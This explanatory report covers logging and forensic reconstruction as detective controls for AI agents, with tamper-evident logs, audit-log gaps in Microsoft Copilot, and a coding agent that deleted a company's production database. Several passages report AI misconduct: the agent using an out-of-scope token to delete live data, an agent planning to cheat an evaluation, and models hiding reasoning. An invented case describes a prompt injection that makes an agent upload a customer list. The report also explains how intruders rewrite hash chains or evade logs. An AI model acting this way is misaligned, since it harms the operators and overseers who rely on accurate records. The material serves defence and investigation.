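# Logging and Forensic Reconstruction as Detective Controls for AI Agent Systems

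## What agent systems record, and what a detective control does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Agents delete files, send messages and issue payments. When an agent fails or an attacker takes control of it, investigators depend on an audit trail to work out what happened. An audit trail is the set of records an organisation keeps so that someone else can later check who did what, when and under whose authority. Forensic reconstruction means rebuilding the sequence of events, and where possible its causes, from the records that survive.

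*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) applied the established practice of logging to AI agents. It defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent and proposed using them to investigate incidents. Agents are harder to investigate than ordinary programs, whose source code usually shows an investigator what they would do with a given input. An agent's next action depends on text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written, and the same request can produce different actions on different runs. Investigation is harder still if the agent was subverted, meaning that it acted against its operator's purpose, because it may have written some of the records itself.

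### How an agent run proceeds

A model on its own only turns text into text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the model's input and executes the actions specified in its output.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, query a database or use some other service. The harness executes any tool call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The turn ends when the model returns a final message.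 One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The transcript is the ordered record of the inputs, tool calls, results and, if it was kept, the model's reasoning text.

Every tool call passes through the harness, so it is a natural place to log activity. But a call may start further activity that doesn't pass through the harness. If the model asks to run a script, the harness can log the command and the script's output, but it doesn't handle the files and network connections the script opens.

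Larger systems contain several agents. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that gives it tools, and adds that some systems have multiple sub-agents and software to orchestrate them. One agent writes a task into a message, and another takes that message as input and starts its own loop. The two may share a file store, a database or a service account (a login for software rather than a person).

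*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a log that doesn't show where a request began. Agent A hands a task to agent B, B invokes an add-on from another supplier, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service but nothing about A. An investigator can see which agent acted last but can't trace the action back to whoever started it. SC Media, a security trade publication, warns that response teams who don't trace this chain end up restricting the wrong identity. It suggests picking any credential an agent is using and testing whether the system can produce the full chain back to a human within two minutes.

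### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

FedVTE, a US government training service, classifies security controls by purpose. Under its definitions, a preventive control keeps a threat from occurring, a detective control detects and reports actual or attempted unauthorised events, and a corrective control responds to an incident and limits the harm. For a payments agent, a rule that refuses any transfer above a limit without human approval is preventive. An alert about an unusual transfer is detective. Cancelling the transfer and revoking the agent's login is corrective.

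FedVTE's example of a detective control is log monitoring. The monitoring is essential because even a complete log doesn't lead to detection if nobody opens it, though it may still be very useful to an investigator three weeks later. The time to detection runs from the harmful action to the moment someone responsible recognises it.

Prevention should come first, because a leak can't be undone. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), tells managers to prioritise preventive controls. But a preventive rule covers only the cases its writer thought of, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that every rule permits.

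One component can both block actions and record them. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a gate that checks each of a model's tool calls before it runs, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and records the decision. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The tests show that a gate of this kind runs quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle other attacks.

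### Where records arise

Records of an agent's activity arise in four places.

The records closest to the agent are the files it can write: working notes, memory files, command history, and any log in its project folder. These are often the most readable account of a run, but the agent can also edit or delete them, sometimes by accident during a clean-up.

The harness records prompts, responses and tool calls. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that such records are easy to bypass, since a single shell command can start activity that the harness does not record. If the harness also keeps its log on the same machine, under the same user account that runs the agent's commands, the agent can write to that log even if the designers did not intend it.

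The third place to record an agent's activity is the surrounding platform. The operating system can record every program that starts and every file that opens, the network can record connections, and the identity service can record who logged in and with which credentials. An agent can't act on the machine without going through the operating system. But these records lack context. Zheng and colleagues point out that, at this level, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a harmful one.

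Their system, AgentSight, tries to join the two views. It captures the agent's traffic with the model and the operating system's events, both from outside the agent's own code, and links them by three clues: which process started which, whether an action followed a model response within a fraction of a second, and whether a filename or command in the response appears in the action. In a single staged attack, the developers had an agent build a program whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37 and kept the chain from the web page to the outgoing file. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these clues fail when an agent leaves a file behind and an unrelated program acts on it hours later. The AgentLoupe system labels the file itself, so that later events carry the identity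 of the model exchange that produced the file. It worked in two case studies, but its developers acknowledge that they have not measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost.

Third parties hold the remaining records: the company that runs the model, the cloud host, the bank and the website the agent used. The agent usually can't alter these records, but the operator has to request them and doesn't control how long they are kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases usually omit sensitive material such as the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. They recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and release them to investigators on request.

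Sorting records this way matters because a record supports a claim only to the extent that it would have looked different if the claim were false. The weight of a record R as evidence for a claim H is the ratio P(R | H) / P(R | not H). Suppose H is "no customer data left the company" and R is a clean log that shows no transfers. If the agent could not alter the log, and the log covers transfers, R is very unlikely when H is false, so the ratio is large. If a subverted agent could edit the log, it might well have left a clean one whether or not data left, so the ratio falls towards one. An incriminating entry in the same log keeps more of its weight because a subverted agent has less reason to invent one, although an attacker might do so to blame another agent.

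Three properties decide how much an investigator can do with a set of records.

Coverage is the share of relevant events that the records contain. Nian and colleagues distinguish events with no entry from events whose entry has too little detail to use, such as a database call logged without the query or the data it returned. They also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, then whether the rule was followed is undecidable, no matter how many events the log holds. For example, a log with no approval field can't be used to check a rule that payments need approval.

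A record has integrity if it hasn't changed since it was written. Techniques such as hash chains can expose later edits, but they can't recover an event that nobody logged. Integrity also doesn't make a record's content true, so a well-protected log of an agent's false statement proves only that the agent made the statement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, treats a record's protection separately from its origin. It distinguishes records that the running software emitted, records that a person or model inferred afterwards, and records that the agent declared about itself, and it ranks declared records as the weakest.

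Attribution traces an action to the agent, credential, person or organisation responsible. It depends on every link in between, so a single shared service account can break it.

### Four questions for any incident

An investigator can put the same four questions to every case:

1. Did the action occur?
2. Who or what performed it?
3. What caused it?
4. What was the agent aiming at?

Good logs can settle the first two. Cause is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues observe that a log can record that a sub-agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. Testing that takes an experiment, such as replaying the run without the message. An incident may also have several causes. Ezell and colleagues sort them into system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (what the agent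 encountered while working) and cognitive errors (where it misread or misjudged something). If hostile text on a web page leads an agent to leak a user's data, both the page and the lack of a filter to catch the text are causes.

The agent's aim is harder still to establish. The chain of thought is sometimes very good evidence of it. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned in its reasoning text to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. They also cite the finding that penalising a model for such reasoning during training can lead it to hide the behaviour, so a confession in the reasoning text deserves more weight than an innocent explanation. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, records only what an observer can see at the boundary between the agent and other systems. SC Media advises responders to collect what the agent had available, what it selected and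 what came back, since they will not be able to collect the model's internal reasoning. That advice is sensible for containing an incident, but it leaves the fourth question unanswered.

### Three kinds of subversion

Agents come to act against their operators in three main ways. In prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In a compromise of code or credentials, an attacker alters the harness, a tool or the model, or steals a key and acts in the agent's name. Finally, even without an attack, the model may pursue a goal its developers did not intend, for example by satisfying the measure of success while neglecting the task.

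NIST classifies these risks slightly differently. It groups prompt injection with training data poisoning, lists models with deliberately planted backdoors separately, and counts uncompromised models with misaligned objectives as a further risk. It sets aside weak authentication as a problem that agents share with other software. That suits an agency looking for what is new about agents, but an investigator also has to consider stolen credentials, because the thief's actions appear in the same logs.

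A line in such a log might record that the account svc-agents successfully uploaded customers.csv to an outside address at 14:03. The same line would appear whether a poisoned document instructed the agent to send the file, someone with a stolen key sent it without the agent, an altered tool swapped in the wrong file, or the model treated sending it as a quick way to finish its task. The remedy depends on the cause, so the operator would have to block the document's source in the first case, revoke keys and rebuild the machine in the second or third, and stop using the model for this work in the last.

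### Two agents and a poisoned document

An invented case shows what could have produced that line. An employee asks a coordinator agent for a summary of a supplier's proposal. The coordinator passes the job to a reader agent, and both agents use the account svc-agents. The proposal contains a hidden sentence telling any AI system that reads it to upload the customer list to an outside address. The reader agent uploads the list. Afterwards the investigator has six records.

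| Record | Where it arose | Did the upload occur? | Who performed it? | What caused it? | What was the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's message: "Summarise the supplier's proposal" | Harness | No evidence | Shows who delegated the job | The message did not ask for an upload | Gives the assigned task only |
| Reader agent opens the proposal (name and time, no text) | Harness | No evidence | No evidence | A candidate, no more | No evidence |
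| Reader agent calls the upload tool with the file and address; result "success" | Harness | Yes, if the harness is sound | The reader agent, on the same condition | No evidence | No evidence |
| svc-agents gains access to the customer list | Identity service | Access only | One of the two agents, or a thief | No evidence | No evidence |
| Outside file host receives a file of matching size at 14:03 | Third party | Yes, independently | Someone on the company's network | No evidence | No evidence |
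| Reader agent's note: "Sent customer list, supplier needs it for onboarding" | File the agent can write | Its own claim | Its own claim | Its own claim | Its own claim |

The upload almost certainly happened, because the harness and file host logs agree, and nobody who controlled only the reader agent could have altered both. Only the upload call in the harness log shows which agent performed it, because the identity service recorded only a shared account. If the agents had used separate accounts, the identity service would have provided a second, independent record of which one made the upload.

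The investigator's only evidence of cause is that the agent opened the proposal shortly before the upload, and closeness in time proves very little. Inspecting the proposal now may not settle the question, because the attacker may have since replaced it with a clean copy. Even if the hidden sentence is still there, it may not have reached the model, because the software that converts documents to text may have dropped it or the harness may have cut the document short. The missing evidence is the model's input, the exact text the harness sent at each step.

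If the complete input contains the hidden sentence just before the upload call, prompt injection becomes by far the best explanation, and investigators can test it by replaying the run without the sentence. If the input contains nothing of the sort, they can rule out injection and turn to the tools, the keys and the model. Without the input, all six records are consistent with all three kinds of subversion. The agent's note doesn't help to distinguish them, because a hijacked model, an overeager model or an intruder covering their tracks might have written it.

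The model's aim would be uncertain even if the input had been saved. The model may have treated the hidden sentence as a legitimate part of its job and been trying to help, and the six records neither confirm nor rule out that explanation.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, measured what happens when investigators work with gaps like this one. They took 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank and gave two language models the job of investigator. In their worked case an agent reads a bill, sends money to the account number printed on it, and cites its source as "in-3". The evidence packet leaves out the user's request, so whether the user had also supplied that number is unanswerable, and the right response is to say so. The citation has a similar problem. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the number, B the labels the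 agent cited, and m the table that links each label to a record. The records that both contain the number and carry the agent's citation are then

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}.

With records in H and labels in B but no m, nobody can work out J. They can only guess.

Anthropic's Sonnet, one of the two models, found every place where the value occurred in all 64 cases. In 26 of the 28 cases that required the missing table, it guessed a source, and 22 of those guesses happened to match the full record. An evaluation that checked only for correct answers would have passed those 22. Both models gave more supported answers when they had the table. The task was narrow, matching exact strings in a simulated bank, and a confirmed citation still doesn't show that the cited record influenced the agent. But guessing is worrying in a tool that companies might use to read their logs, because someone reading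 an incident report couldn't tell a lucky guess from a finding.

An agent system can lose the record of its model's input through ordinary engineering. Bolin explains that in Codex, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the earlier input with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item. A harness that keeps only its current prompt then loses the readable text of the earlier input. Copying each request to a separate log as it is sent would save that text, but the operator still couldn't read the encrypted part of the model's input after the replacement.

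## Tamper-evident logs, and a log that missed events

A saved copy of the model's input is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since. An intruder who gains access to an agent's machine can often access its log files too. Cryptography can expose edits to those files, though it can't prevent them.

### A proposed format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a common format for AI agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts are working papers that lapse after at most six months unless their authors renew them, and the IETF says to cite them only as "work in progress". The "Standards Track" status in the header is Sharif's aim. The IETF's status page for the first version, which he submitted in March 2026, lists it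 as an individual submission with no intended status. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

Sharif's draft also has competitors. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the platform operating the log should sign every entry, so that an agent can't forge its own trail. Another IETF draft proposes an architecture that links an agent's instructions, delegations, permissions and actions. Sharif's draft is still worth examining because it is specific enough to show what such a log would contain and where it would fall short.

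Each record describes one event in a session, which is a bounded stretch of one agent's work. Every record must have twelve fields.

| Purpose | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the record and the time of the event | record_id, timestamp |
| Identify the agent and the run | agent_id, agent_version, session_id, trust_level |
| Describe the event | action_type, action_detail, outcome |
| Place the writing of the record before, during or after the action | record_phase |
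| Link to the previous record | parent_record_id, prev_hash |

The trust level runs from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4, for full mutual authentication with continuous monitoring. The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a human or a higher authority, errors, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. A delegation record must name the agent that receives the task. In the invented case of the poisoned proposal, this record would give investigators a firm link from the coordinator to the reader agent.

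They would still not find the hidden sentence in the log. To protect privacy, the draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, so the log holds hashes of them instead. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output. If the operator kept the proposal's text in a separate store, a hash in the log could confirm that the stored copy is the text the agent received. Without that copy, the hash is useless. The draft also makes the input hash field optional, so the log may not contain the hash at all.

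Hashing also protects privacy less well than the draft suggests. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content, which is right for a long document, but a short or predictable value can be guessed. Anyone who suspects that a field holds one of 10,000 known account numbers can hash all 10,000 and look for the match.

The record_phase field is new. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, had eleven mandatory fields, and people who built software from it noticed that an operator could write every entry after the event, follow the rules completely, and still have no evidence that a check had ever stopped anything. The August version requires the recorder to log a refused or escalated decision before the action would have run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the recorder must also write an entry before any payment, any delegation and any change to an outside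 system, then a second entry with the result. An investigator who found an authorisation with no matching result would then have reason to suspect a crash or a missing record. But the phase is only the writer's claim, and the log can't show by itself whether an entry came before an event in the outside world.

The August version also allows the agent to record its own actions at L0 and L1. From L2 upwards, a separate component, such as a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, should record them and sign with its own key. In IETF usage, "should" is a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, so an operator could claim L2 and still let the agent keep its own log.

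The draft is unfinished in smaller ways too. The session identifier in its worked example doesn't follow the format that its own rules demand.

### How a hash chain works

Hashing each record separately would give little protection, because an intruder who edits a record can replace its hash as well, or remove both. A hash chain makes each hash depend on everything before it. Let r₁, r₂, … be the records, H the hash function, and h₀ a fixed starting value. Then

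h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i),

where || means joining two strings end to end. Writing out the fourth hash shows the dependence:

h₄ = H(H(H(H(h₀ || r₁) || r₂) || r₃) || r₄).

Suppose a forger produces a different list of four records with the same h₄. The last step then gives the same output for both lists. If its inputs differ, the forger has found two inputs with the same hash. If they are the same, r₄ and h₃ agree in both lists, and the same reasoning applies to the step that produced h₃. Because the lists differ somewhere, some step must have different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. A holder of h₄ should also keep the number of records, to rule out a list of another length.

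Readers can check this by hand with a toy hash function. Let H be the remainder when 7 × h_{i−1} + r_i is divided by 100, where h₀ = 0 and r_i is record i coded as a number. Record 2 logs a £500 payment sent by a payments agent, and an intruder changes the amount to £50.

| Record | Code | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Session starts | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2. Agent pays £500 (changed to £50) | 500 (50) | 77 | 27 |
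| 3. Bank confirms payment | 23 | 62 | 12 |
| 4. Session ends | 94 | 28 | 78 |

If the intruder changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 27 at record 2, where the log has 77. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because changing £500 to £600 would leave the remainder at 77 and go unnoticed. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, which makes such a match far less likely.

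A more careful intruder would recompute the rest of the chain and write 27, 12 and 78 into the log. Every link then matches, so only someone who kept the original final hash, 28, can tell the forged log from the original. The intruder could also delete records 3 and 4 and leave a valid chain of two records.

Someone outside the log writer's control must hold the newest hash. This could be another company, or a timestamping service that signs each hash with its arrival time. This protects only the records up to the last hash the holder received. If the operator sends out a hash every hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of records without detection.

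Sharif's format stores each record's hash in the next record, which gives the same chain in a slightly different arrangement. The closing record of a session contains a summary hash covering all the earlier records, and the draft advises operators to keep that hash in a separate system. If an agent runs for a week, the summary hash isn't available until the end of that week. Outside timestamps on individual records would cover the period before then, but they are optional and take roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds each, so the draft suggests requesting them in batches. Its implementation notes offer a better suggestion, which is to keep a second copy of the log in append-only storage run by someone other than the agent's operator and compare the two copies every hour or day.

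### Signatures and disposable keys

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Signing the records stops an intruder who has only the log files, but one who also has the private key can change record 2, rebuild the chain and sign the new version. If the private key is stored on the agent's machine, an intruder who breaks into that machine may well get both.

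Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked on this problem in the late 1990s, and their answer was to keep changing the key and destroy the old ones. The logging machine starts with a secret key k₁ and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record it computes a tag, which is a checksum that requires the key, and then it replaces the key with its own hash:

t_i = MAC(k_i, h_i),  k_{i+1} = H(k_i), erase k_i.

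MAC stands for message authentication code, the standard name for a keyed checksum. If an intruder takes over the machine just after record 3, they find k₄ and can compute every later key, but computing k₂ would require reversing the hash function. The intruder therefore can't produce a valid tag for an altered record 2, and the trusted machine, which can recompute every key from k₁, will detect the change. Cryptographers call this property forward security.

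The intruder can still delete recent records and let the log stop, which looks much like a crash. The scheme also fails if a backup or a snapshot of the machine's memory preserved an old key. An intruder who holds the current key can also forge every later tag.

That last limit matters less for prompt injection than for a stolen machine, because a malicious document that redirects the model doesn't by itself give anyone the logging key. The harness will keep tagging accurate records of the harmful calls as long as it hasn't been compromised and keeps the key out of the agent's reach. If an attacker has altered the harness, only the records from before the takeover remain protected.

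### Merkle trees

To check one record against h₄, a verifier using a hash chain needs that record, the hash before it and every record after it. This is manageable for a single agent, since hashing a day's 10,000 records takes a little over a second on the draft's timings. It becomes a problem when a log has millions of entries or when an outsider should see only one entry.

A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs. For four records:

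a_i = H(r_i), b₁₂ = H(a₁ || a₂), b₃₄ = H(a₃ || a₄), root = H(b₁₂ || b₃₄).

To prove that r₂ is in the log, the operator supplies r₂, a₁ and b₃₄. The verifier computes a₂, then b₁₂, then the root, and compares it with the root they already hold. The proof includes two hashes because the log has four records and log₂ 4 = 2. For about a million records, it would include 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The other records stay private unless someone can guess their contents.

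An operator can also use a tree to prove that they have only added to the log. Suppose the log grows from four records to eight. The new root is H(R₄ || S), where R₄ is the old root and S is the root of records 5 to 8. An auditor who kept R₄ needs only S to check the new root and confirm that the first four records haven't changed. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published a tree-shaped log in which the size of both kinds of proof grows with the logarithm of the log's length. A dishonest operator could still show one root to the auditor and another to a customer, so people who hold roots need to compare them.

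### What a valid chain proves

With any of these methods, if an outsider received the newest hash at noon and a log presented a month later matches it, nobody has changed the records covered by that hash since noon. The match doesn't show that the entries were true when written, or that the recorder logged every event.

Privacy law makes even the narrower conclusion harder to maintain, because people may have a right to have their data erased, and erasing a record breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a tombstone, a stub that stores the original record's hash, so that software checking the log can accept the break. In the toy example, a tombstone in place of record 2 would store the number 77, and record 3 would still match it.

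But the old hash can verify only the deleted content, not the tombstone. The draft doesn't require a new signature on the tombstone, so an intruder could replace an incriminating record with a tombstone that gives a privacy request as the reason. The deletion would be visible, but the reason would be unverified. An investigator who finds a tombstone near the time of an incident should ask for the privacy request. The draft also allows the tombstone to keep a fingerprint of the full content, which can show that a surviving copy of the deleted material is genuine.

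### Five conditions for an audit

Integrity is one of five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for a defensible audit. They describe an audit's verdict as five items, each of which depends on a different condition: the action, its context, whether it broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record.

| Condition | Question it answers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
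| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions with an entry; share of the necessary details that survive in those entries |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery |
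| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the record? | A four-level scale of protection; time needed to verify the log |

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a log shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email, but omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a human approved the second attempt. Both entries are accurate, but an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or got around the check. Their measure also can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that left no record, as they acknowledge. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

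Under their definition, a run is auditable if it meets a threshold on seven of these measures. They give no guidance on what the thresholds should be, so a company can't yet use the definition to judge whether its logs are good enough.

The integrity scale runs from no protection (level 0) through append-only storage (level 1) and hash chains (level 2) to digital signatures (level 3). It doesn't account for who holds the newest hash and the keys. The intruder in the toy example defeated a level 2 log by rewriting the whole chain, and could have defeated a level 3 log by also taking the key. Level 1 storage would have stopped both attacks if another organisation had run it.

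Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that agents need better audit trails and could have them.

They start with a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their tool analysed the code without running it and produced 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan measured security, not logging. The findings are also better treated as warnings to investigate than as confirmed defects, since only 134 of the 617 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 raw findings as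 likely false alarms, mostly because the tool had flagged deliberate design choices.

Their evidence on overhead is stronger. Aegis, the tool-call gate, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99% of the calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. Aegis also writes signed, hash-chained records and works with 14 agent frameworks. It records the agent that made the call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

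The third piece of evidence is a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text after the logs are gone, though it has to be in place beforehand. As each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to that agent's secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. Later, an auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the final text, scores each stretch against each key, and marks the points where the best match changes.

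The researchers tested groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%, and the order of the agents' segments scored 0.91 to 0.95 for similarity to the real order. The researchers then damaged the material by removing the agents' names, shuffling the boundaries between turns, or replacing sensitive passages with placeholders. With all names removed, the method scored 21.5% to 24.5% for identifying agents, while the comparison methods scored 0% to 4.2%.

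Those last figures are hard to interpret because *Auditable Agents* doesn't explain how the team calculated the score. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, and the comparison methods scored far lower, so the score presumably depends on more than naming one agent.

Even at its best, this kind of recovery has a narrow use. It could show which agent wrote a paragraph in a report, but not which agent uploaded a customer list, because an upload leaves no prose to analyse. It also doesn't reconstruct which agents communicated with each other, and it can't repair an altered record. Nobody in these tests was trying to remove the pattern. Adding a signature later doesn't help much either, because it protects the log only from that moment on and can't show that the log was intact before then.

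The same group built all three tools, as it acknowledges, and examined only open-source systems. It has not yet audited one working system from start to finish. Its five conditions are still a useful checklist, and the next case failed the most basic one.

### Files missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's documents and email. When it uses a file in an answer, the audit log should record the file and the user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman found that this entry was sometimes missing, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He was testing a product for Pistachio, a security training company, and needed Copilot to generate log entries. A user could cause the omission on purpose with no special skill, and it could also happen by accident.

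An employee about to join a competitor could have used the gap to read documents unnoticed. Companies that keep access logs for legal reasons may have had incomplete records even if nobody meant any harm.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft the same day. By his account, which is the only source for Microsoft's replies, Copilot's behaviour changed within a week, while the report's status still suggested that Microsoft was trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish from the 18th. He asked when it would issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it gives CVEs to fixes that customers must act on, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When he objected that this wasn't Microsoft's published policy, it told him it had rated the fault "important", not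 "critical". On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers.

The fault was public before his report. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security company Zenity, had shown it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. That left a year in which an insider could have learned of the gap from a conference talk.

In 2026 Microsoft issued a CVE for a different Copilot flaw, even though it had already fixed the flaw and users had nothing to do. Microsoft stated in its notice that the purpose was "to provide further transparency". So a flaw can receive a CVE even when customers don't need to act. A higher severity rating might explain why Microsoft treated the two cases differently.

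Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix a few days after its release and found that the log named the files again. The test was one request by one person, so it shows that the fix worked in an ordinary case, but not that it stopped every way of keeping a file's name out of the log. Korman wrote that the log was empty before the fix, whereas Office 365 IT Pros describes an entry that lacked the file's name. Such an entry is more useful to an investigator than an empty log, because it at least shows that someone used Copilot at that moment and gives the investigator a reason to ask what for.

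The gap also makes old logs weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an employee read a payroll file through Copilot, and the log has no entry for it. If the log missed a fraction m of such accesses, the lack of an entry is 1/m times as likely if the employee never read the file as if they did. At a miss rate of 1%, this ratio is 100, so the lack of an entry is strong evidence that the employee didn't read the file. If the employee knew how to avoid the log, m is close to 1 and the lack of an entry is almost no evidence. Korman gives no miss rate. A company that never heard of the fault would keep treating its logs from before August 2025 as strong evidence.

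A hash chain over the Copilot log would not have helped. Every link would have matched, because nobody had altered anything.

### Complete mediation

The Copilot log lacked complete mediation. Under complete mediation, every access passes through the point that records it. Computer security first applied the idea to permission checks. For logging, the recording point must lie on every route to the data, write the entry before releasing the data, and refuse access if it can't write the entry. If all three conditions hold, no access can happen without an entry.

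The storage service can log an assistant's use of a file when it hands over the contents, or the assistant can report afterwards which files went into its answer. The assistant's reports make a more readable log, but they depend on its software reporting correctly every time. Neither Korman nor the replies he quotes explain the cause of the Copilot fault. Since the log entry depended on features of the exchange as well as on whether Copilot used the file, logging probably relied on a step after the file was accessed.

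Recording at the storage service isn't enough either if the assistant can read the same text elsewhere. Many assistants answer from a search index or a saved copy without opening the original, so those copies need their own recording points. The requirement to refuse access also means that a fault in the logging system would stop everyone's work, and many companies would rather lose some log entries than a day's business.

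A gate such as Aegis gives complete mediation over the tool calls that go through it, but not over file access, because an approved call can run a script that opens a hundred files. Anyone who claims that an agent's log is complete therefore needs to say which actions it covers, since the log may record every tool call and still miss some file reads.

To find missing entries, operators have to compare the log with something else. The simplest method is to perform known actions and check whether the entries appear. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of this kind on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, in case the entries were slow to arrive, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events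 it should contain.

The audit log did not record when someone changed an agent's login requirements, changed its conversation logging, shared it, or published it. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off the record of its conversations, published the new version and extracted data, without any of those changes appearing in the audit log. Microsoft's separate log of Copilot conversations would not have captured the anonymous sessions, because it covers only users who have logged in. Datadog doesn't report that anyone did this.

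Microsoft rated the fault "important" and repaired it by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. In November, two of them, the changes to login requirements and to conversation logging, were no longer appearing reliably. Datadog sent more test data over the following months. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, but Datadog still saw it when it published its findings eight days later. An operator who tested the log only in October would have missed the failure that appeared within weeks.

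Entries can also go missing between the log and the people who read it. Security teams usually copy events from many systems into one monitoring tool. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide from a security training institute, warns that one widely used Microsoft 365 feed carries only about 40% of the audit log's activity by default, and that nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing. Copilot's entries never reach the monitoring tool if nobody has subscribed to the right category. Operators should therefore check that test actions appear on the screen where an analyst would look for them, and repeat the test after every change to the software.

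## A coding agent deletes a production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and customer records. Recording the deletion was fairly easy, but recovering the data and finding out why the agent had acted were much harder.

### The deletion at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system that customers don't use. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

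To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program log in to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. He says he didn't know this and that it wasn't shown on Railway's token screen.

The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, the operation volumeDelete and a volume ID. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live service's production data, and its backups were lost with it. According to Crane, it all took nine seconds.

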